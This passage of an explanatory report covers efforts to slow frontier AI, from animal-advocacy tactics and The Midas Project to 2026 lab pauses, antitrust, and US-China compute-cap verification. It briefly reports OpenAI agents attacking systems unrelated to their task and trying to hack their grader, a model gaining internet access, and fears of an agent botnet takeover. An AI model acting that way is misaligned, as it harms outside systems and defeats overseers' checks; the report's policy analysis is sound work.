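Tyler Johnston, who used to work on such campaigns at The Humane League, thinks most of the results can be explained by whether holding out would cost the company at least as much as agreeing. Suppose a supermarket chain sells 20 million dozen eggs a year, and a campaign would cost it $5 million a year in lost customers and wasted staff time. Switching to cage-free eggs costs 19 cents a dozen, or $3.8 million a year, so the chain agrees. If giving up eggs altogether would cost it $30 million, the same campaign fails. Campaigners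 would need to do six times as much damage to win the larger demand, and shoppers who sign a petition against cages might take the supermarket's side.

Narrow reforms can also divide an industry by giving some producers a reason to defend them, which a ban on the product would not do. Farmers who have paid to meet Proposition 12's standards do not want Congress to let cheaper rivals back into California. Brent Hershey, a Pennsylvania pork producer who has travelled to Washington at least five times to defend the law, told Sentient that the dispute was "absolute civil war in the pig industry".

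The same mechanism can hurt compliant farmers when buyers break their promises. Vesper, which sells market data, reports signs that farmers have built more cage-free capacity than buyers want, and that some now sell cage-free eggs as ordinary ones.

### Should AI campaigners copy this?

Jamie Harris, who has studied the history of several social movements, argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates should pressure companies. Harris pointed to about 3,000 corporate policies that animal advocates had won in a decade, and to similar results in other movements. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and pressure probably hastened Starbucks' move to Fair Trade coffee.

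Harris thought AI safety had experts who advised governments and volunteers who held protests, but lacked groups with full-time staff to put steady pressure on particular companies. Harris suggested that AI safety donors could pay to borrow campaigners from the animal movement, since AI safety was short of experienced staff and the animal movement was short of money.

Johnston liked the idea but doubted that a campaign could threaten the enormous losses needed to make an AI company accept a safeguard that slowed it down. A food company knows roughly what cage-free eggs will cost, whereas an AI company that falls behind might lose its whole market. Harris replied that the race also makes AI companies easier to hurt, since even a few months' delay could be a serious threat.

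Johnston partly accepted this reply, but campaigners would still need a way to cause the delay, and a protest outside an office doesn't do that. A company would also compare the threatened delay with the delay from agreeing to the demand, so Harris's point is strongest for demands that barely slow a lab, such as publishing test results.

Johnston was also concerned that nobody had written the AI equivalent of a cage-free standard. A campaign can't ask a lab to accept an outside audit without saying who will carry it out and what would count as failure. Animal groups faced a similar problem with slower-growing chickens, because researchers had not yet established which breeds suffered least. They asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. Johnston thought AI labs could make a similar promise if there were a certifier that both sides trusted.

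### The Midas Project

In 2024 Johnston founded a nonprofit, The Midas Project, to try the method on AI companies. Its first big target was Cognition, a startup worth about $2 billion that makes Devin, a software agent that writes and runs code. Cognition had published no safety policy, and The Midas Project asked it to release one that included tests for dangerous capabilities.

A critic objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so it had little to do with the worst risks. Johnston replied that a new group needed targets it could beat. Animal campaigners had started by persuading local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to McDonald's.

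The results were modest. In *The Midas Project*, on the funding site Manifund, Johnston reports that Cognition released only an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the product. By then the project had spent less than $25,000 and had one full-time employee. Johnston argued that companies ignore such campaigns below a certain size. That is plausible, but it also means we can learn little from this failure about whether a well-funded campaign would work.

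The project has since acted more as a watchdog over OpenAI. In September 2026 it accused the company of breaking California's new AI safety law at least three times. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy. OpenAI promised in its policy to rate every new model's risk in four categories, including loss of human control, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the models it had released since. OpenAI said that it was "confident" it had complied and that it had tested the models under a different internal framework.

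This resembles a cage-free campaign after the deadline has passed, except that advocates have the advantage that breaking a promise may now be illegal. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company has also used the courts against its critics. Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* lists the Midas Project among the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

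Public anger did win a concession from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that autumn. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI rules. After an intense backlash, Brockman reportedly decided not to fulfil the promise (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The concession was very easy to make, because it saved him money and did not affect what OpenAI builds.

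### Holly Elmore's lesson from the same movement

In 2023 several people told Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, that they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" than hold public protests. Elmore answered that The Humane League holds protests too, and that it benefits from more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, which breaks into farms to film inside and take animals out. Meat companies are more willing to talk to moderates when the alternative is dealing with radicals.

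Elmore therefore wants the AI safety movement to loudly demand an indefinite global pause on the most advanced models. The demand is simple enough for the public to understand, and it makes companies prove that their systems are safe instead of leaving critics to prove them dangerous. Elmore acknowledges that the issue could become partisan, and that algorithms could keep improving during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

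Elmore also distrusts safety researchers who work inside the labs, because the public finds it strange that someone would help build something they consider deadly. When Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on restraint appears earlier, announced a move to Anthropic, Elmore replied only "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Animal advocates are more relaxed about this. Elmore gives the example of the meat company Tyson Foods, which The Humane League attacked while another animal charity praised it for investing in cultivated meat.

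The experiments described earlier give some support to the claim that radical groups help moderates. But in animal advocacy, companies granted the moderates' demand, while Direct Action Everywhere is nowhere near its goal of ending animal farming. If the same thing happened with AI, calls for a pause would help to win audits and safety tests but not a pause. Elmore accepts that pause campaigning could be useful in this way, but for someone who thinks only a pause will prevent a catastrophe, that outcome would be a failure.

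### Campaigning for others and for oneself

Animals can't vote, strike or sue, so people in the animal movement act mainly for the sake of others. AI safety campaigners are also protecting themselves, since a dangerous AI could kill them as well as the people who built it. Holly Elmore presents the two causes as one, calling existential safety "every person and every animal's safety" in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. One reader argued that AI safety should win support more easily because people don't need to be altruistic to want to survive, and Elmore agreed.

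Self-interest should help a cause win votes, since voting takes little effort. It is a weaker reason to spend years campaigning, because people can benefit from a campaign without joining it, the free-riding that Olson described. People who campaign out of moral conviction are less likely to leave the work to others. This may partly explain why a majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast but few march.

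Self-interest also motivates only people who believe in the danger. Animal campaigners can show sceptics footage of caged hens. AI campaigners can point to agents that have broken into other companies' systems, but they can't show the extinction they warn about, because it hasn't happened.

### Customers, companies and substitutes

The egg campaigns relied less on consumers than one might expect. In a poll quoted in The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), 85% of Americans found cages unacceptable, yet millions of them buy caged eggs. Campaigners got around this by asking companies and voters to choose for everyone at once. Proposition 12 worked rather like the vote in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, where a majority could bind people who would otherwise have taken too much. The method could suit AI, since many people who use a chatbot every day might still vote to regulate its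 maker.

Business customers are another source of pressure. When a commenter doubted that campaigners could influence companies that sell only to other businesses, Johnston replied that caterers had been among the animal movement's greatest successes, because a university or hospital could take a contract worth millions to a competitor. AI campaigners could similarly ask large customers to choose the lab with the best safety record. This would be much easier for them than a boycott, because they could keep using AI. Labs also compete fiercely for researchers, who can move to a rival much more easily than the public can influence either company.

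Because there are only a few frontier labs, campaigners can watch them more easily than thousands of food businesses, but they also have fewer easy wins to build momentum. A refusal also does more harm. If one supermarket keeps selling caged eggs, the hens that supply its cage-free rivals are still better off, whereas one lab that refuses to stop may endanger everyone, including the customers of labs that stopped.

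Cage-free eggs were a good substitute for buyers because they taste the same and cost only a little more. Meat has far fewer substitutes, and the movement has made much less progress in replacing it. Similarly, an AI lab could replace careless testing with careful testing, but it has no comparable substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

### Foreign rivals and the time available

Governments do not see cheaper foreign eggs as a military threat, so California could set its own standard and let farmers elsewhere decide whether its customers were worth the expense. Caged eggs from abroad can undercut local ones, but a government can deal with this through import rules. An American state can also require AI companies to publish their safety policies, but if it tried to stop them from building better models, it would face a federal government that regards AI as a contest with China.

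The egg campaigns also had time. Most companies gave themselves about ten years to change suppliers, and some are now asking for seven more. The share of American hens kept cage-free rose by about 35 percentage points in 11 years, and at that pace it would reach 100% in about 2042. A similar schedule would be too slow for campaigners who expect the decisive years for AI to be over by 2030, though an AI company can change a testing policy much faster than a farmer can rebuild a barn.

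### A warning and a model

The animal movement can be read as evidence that a profitable industry will outlast moral protest. Most people dislike what happens on factory farms, and advocates have had decades to organise, yet the number of animals slaughtered has grown and producers have used legislatures to weaken their opponents. AI companies are richer than egg farmers and have a stronger claim to government support, so on this reading public disapproval is unlikely to stop them.

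Animal advocacy can also be read as a model of how very few people can achieve a great deal. Bollard and Buckland estimate that the campaigns have spared more than 300 million hens from cages, with fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide. As recently as 2012, the Humane Society of the United States had so little hope of ending cages that it backed a compromise to make them bigger.

Which reading applies depends on whether partial reform is enough. Each hen that leaves a cage is better off, whatever happens to the others. Some harms from AI are similar, since every company that stops its products from making deepfakes reduces the number of victims. For these harms, the corporate campaign looks like a good model if campaigners keep checking that companies comply and back the promises with law. But the risk of losing control of an advanced system does not shrink in proportion to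 the number of careful companies. Better testing at one lab may still prevent an accident there, but it can also reassure the public too much, as PETA says cage-free labels do.

The record of animal advocacy is mostly discouraging for an AI pause. Bans on fur farming are among the closest things to a pause that advocates have won, but the fur industry was small and already losing customers, while AI is gaining them quickly. A corporate campaign might still help if it asked each lab for a written promise to pause once its main rivals agreed to do the same, an arrangement that two of the labs' chief executives have said they would prefer. Such a promise would require little of a lab at first, as the egg pledges did, and campaigners would then have to find out whether the labs would keep it.

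## Attempts by companies and lawmakers to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made promises about restraint since 2023. Several have briefly held back some of their own work, but the frontier labs have never paused together.

### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

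No major lab paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date, and it released its first model in November. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but was still building on GPT-4.

No lab released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 during those six months. Training a model takes so long that a lab that had paused would have looked much the same from outside as one that was racing.

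The labs preferred to promise to stop if a danger appeared. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop even if other developers continued, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. A firm in a stag hunt reasons the same way when it expects its rivals to race.

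### What the labs' employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They wanted it to be possible to slow down later, and the statement did not commit any lab to slowing down now.

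The signatories said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is unusually direct evidence that people inside the AI race see it as a coordination problem, though it doesn't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

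An employee risks little by signing a statement that more than a thousand colleagues and rivals have also signed, but the signers included people with real influence over what the labs build, such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need a way to coordinate. Such knowledge is especially valuable in a stag hunt. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved.

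### September 12, 2026

Two months later, over nine hours on a Saturday, leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The times below come from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
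| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the improvement of their models | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | No stock-market listing in 2026 |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", but the details need work | Nothing specific |

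Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

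His plan had three steps. Evaluators would work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

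Evaluators can report how fast a lab is moving, but they don't slow it down. None of the four men named a speed, date or limit that an outsider could check, so their endorsements were weaker than a typical cage-free egg pledge, which has a deadline.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has since begun training its frontier models without live internet access and can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

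These pauses show that a leading lab can stop expensive work without an agreement. But both followed OpenAI's own safety failures, and neither lasted long enough for rivals to gain much. OpenAI also kept selling products, and on September 29, during the second pause, it launched a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently. According to Basu, during Altman's speech at the launch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

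Anthropic's main act of restraint, which did not follow an incident, was to delay training its next model. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

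One reader asked whether the delay was real or whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

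Even a real delay may have little effect. Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time Anthropic's measures would buy:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
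| The same wait set at 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues during it, so the later training run can use better methods. The delays from a waiting period accumulate because each new model must wait before it can help build the next. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates also assume that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

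Meanwhile, AI progress has sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate doesn't show whether the pretraining delay slowed progress, because the delay came later. But a lab progressing at that rate would have to halve its pace just to return to the speed of 2025.

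### Investors

Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. The political scientist Dave Karpf had predicted this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), where he accepted that Amodei was sincerely worried but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then ahead of its competitors, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and planned to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

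Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its stated mission against profit, so a stock market listing doesn't legally oblige it to race. But shareholders who bought shares expecting rapid growth can sell if the company slows down, and employees who own shares lose money when the price falls.

Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI had too much safety work to go public in 2026 and could do that work better as a private company. Staying private was a real but limited sacrifice, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will want growth too.

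### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bars agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition, and customers who lose money as a result can sue for three times their losses. On September 21, nine days after the endorsements, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

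A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe construction. Courts also have reason to be suspicious, because in 1969 American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter rules and permission to limit AI development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).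 But the two requests are compatible, since a company willing to slow down only if its rivals did could want either a law or an agreement that bound them.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Legal experts disagree about whether existing law can already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked several contributors to debate the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

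Antitrust law is an obstacle only to private agreements between companies. A company can still slow down alone, and Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption before addressing safety. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, but this depends on the government wanting to slow AI.

### The White House and China

On September 13, the day after the endorsements, President Trump played down the idea and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted the need for some regulation but didn't say what kind. He argued that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks.

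On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead.

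The American lead over China sets a limit even for people who want to slow AI down. Amodei wrote in September that if democratic countries slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In November he estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay that set American developers back a full six weeks would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

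Export controls on chips could lengthen the United States' lead over China in AI. Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain China. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The case against slowing down

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argue that a slowdown would only let adversaries without such concerns catch up. Berkowitz noted that no one in China was having similar doubts. If the most powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, an American slowdown might change who builds it without making anyone safer. It could even make people less safe if the new leader were more careless or used the technology to threaten its neighbours.

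A delay also postpones benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year means six million more people die. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than are lost only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. People who take that danger seriously will think a delay could easily do this, but those who consider extinction a fantasy will expect the delay only to cause deaths.

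The time gained by a pause might also be wasted, as Amodei thinks it would have been in 2023. An opponent can make the same argument now, since the most important models will always be ones nobody has built yet. Even without a pause, companies have some commercial reason to make their products safe. At the White House, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that safety "is how trust is earned". This incentive is a good reason to expect fewer errors in products customers use, but it gives a lab much less reason to worry about harm to anyone else.

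Opponents also doubt the companies' motives. On September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. He wrote that refusing would show their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The challenge was useful because restraint that costs money is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But it can't distinguish a cynical company from one that sincerely fears both the technology and its rivals, since neither would stop for long on its own. Sacks's two arguments also conflict, because if slowing down would hand the lead to China, the companies would be right to refuse the challenge. Since then, both companies have delayed some work on their own, though by weeks rather than months.

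### Should AI companies write the rules?

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells AI to banks, telephone companies and defence ministries. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few large American companies setting both the safety standards and the speed of progress. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls this arrangement a cartel.

Gomez compares it to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as raters of bonds, without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. These firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave their top rating to the mortgage securities that later helped cause the financial crisis. His other example is from 1985, when European carmakers sought an exemption from competition law, arguing that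 cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has an interest here too. His examples are a strong argument against letting the labs choose and pay their own inspectors, but a weaker one against pacing itself, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up. A licensing system with high fixed costs would favour the largest companies, so whether a slowdown protects them depends mainly on how lawmakers design it.

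Karpf makes a similar argument about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the relationship would resemble that between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts. He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

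METR's record since then is mixed evidence on this point. It said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI progress was accelerating, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to say. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. An evaluator with legal powers could at least show such evidence to a regulator.

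### What lawmakers have proposed

Most American proposals would make AI development more open or more careful without directly slowing it:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Require safety plans and a way to shut down the most expensive models | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Ban on state AI laws | Stop states from regulating AI for ten years | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99–1 in July 2025 |
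| California's SB 53 | Make the largest developers publish safety policies and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Let labs share information about threats without breaking antitrust law | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Bernie Sanders's plan | Force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal | Proposed in September 2026 |

Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, is the only one in this section who wants to stop frontier development outright. Berkowitz suggests that fear of such a drastic measure may be one reason the companies offered to restrain themselves. Harsher proposals can make milder ones more acceptable, just as radical groups sometimes make moderates more acceptable.

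The bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has support in both parties but is much narrower. Its exemption covers sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). An agreement among labs to slow down would presumably need a broader exemption.

The debate over SB 1047 shows how the companies responded when a specific rule was close to becoming law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires less of developers. Campaigners accuse OpenAI of breaking that law.

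States have led so far because Congress is divided. In September, Garekar thought Congress was unlikely to pass significant AI safety legislation before a major incident. The midterm elections may have improved the chances, since control in Washington will soon shift and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. But industry and the White House could still offer a weak federal law in exchange for ending stronger state laws. Amodei opposes this and wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they have followed the rules.

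### Pace first or pause first?

In an essay of November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. The law would prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement and limit how fast the frontier as a whole advanced. The government could block any release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable danger to the public.

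To limit AI's role in building its successors, Amodei suggests that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own experiment lasts only 14 days per model. The gap is what one would expect from a company willing to slow down further if its rivals must too.

Amodei still rejects a pause, and defends Anthropic's place at the front of the race with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice and new employees say they joined because of it, rivals become interested in the practice. A company in second place could also set a good example, however, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful, and that this does more harm than good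 if even Anthropic's precautions are far too weak.

Lifland supports risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, but wants to pause AI research and development before negotiating anything else. He would also rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research than let them continue whenever safety seems to have kept up. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes about what is safe.

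This stems from their disagreement, described earlier, about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping the researchers. But even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the usual American lead over China, so his slowdown would also require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

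## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI and check compliance

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused AI development without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They think that if both countries paused, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long slowdown would therefore have to start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that could train advanced models.

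### Four levels of agreement

The United States and China could aim for a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI, shared safety tests, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, or a full pause. Each option would require them to give up more than the one before.

A ban on dangerous uses of AI would be the easiest agreement to sign, because neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI companies would lose almost no business. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably agree on such a treaty, and criticises him for conceding nothing more. But a signature alone would be weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

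Shared testing would require more openness. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would gain from exchanging tests and safeguards, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power and may make the next breakthrough in safety. China also has experience to share from requiring companies to register and test their models. But a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to do something dangerous. For example, questions that test whether a model can attack a power grid could also be useful to someone who wanted to attack one. Testing also would not slow AI development unless both governments agreed on what happens when a model fails.

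Limiting how fast AI systems can improve themselves would slow progress directly. For example, both countries could adopt the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes for American companies. Compliance would be hard to check because a company could secretly have a new model do research using the same chips that serve its customers.

A full pause would require the most trust, because a country that broke it could gain a lot while its rival kept to it. But in one respect, a pause would be easier to check than a speed limit. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while a few engineers could break a speed limit's waiting period by giving a new model a prohibited task.

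Companies have not agreed on what a speed limit should measure. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions several possibilities, including what the models can do and how a company divides its compute between serving customers and developing new systems. Leicht had seen little substantive response to Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

### What inspectors could check

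Most proposals start with chips, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would set the upper limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Every way of enforcing such a limit has gaps:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it work now? |
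|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production | New AI chips and their buyers | Older chips and secret factories | Yes, if manufacturers cooperate |
| Locating chips | Undeclared data centres | Smuggled chips and small clusters | Partly; chips that report their own location need development |
| Measuring power use | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Monitoring training runs | Runs that are too large or use banned methods | Runs on undeclared chips | Partly; automatic monitoring needs development |
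| Sending inspectors | False declarations about known sites | Sites nobody knows about | Yes, if governments let them in |
| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff stay silent | Yes, but unreliably |

Chip production is a good place to start checking compliance because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Most come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But China also makes AI chips, and counting those would require access to Chinese factories. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

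Power use reveals the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. But a country could break the treaty with a much smaller site. If an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, about 400 of them could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. They would cost around $12 million and use about half a megawatt, too little to distinguish the site from an ordinary factory.

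Inspectors inside a data centre could check whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later make the same check possible with fewer visits, but they are at an early stage of development. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips were, because an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

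AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expresses more confidence in simple methods. It proposes that inspectors work alongside employees at labs and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for sites the inspectors know about, but they could miss a training run at a secret data centre.

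Research on better algorithms leaves few physical traces, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, which makes the task more manageable. However, the Soviet Union hid the scale of a biological weapons programme involving a similar number of people for almost twenty years.

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If four methods each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will. But a government might defeat all four at once by hiding the project on a military base, where inspection conflicts most with security.

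### A draft treaty

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

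The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs their treaty. It sets three rules for training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed without approval |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, including ones more powerful than R1, but companies could not train new ones with that much compute.

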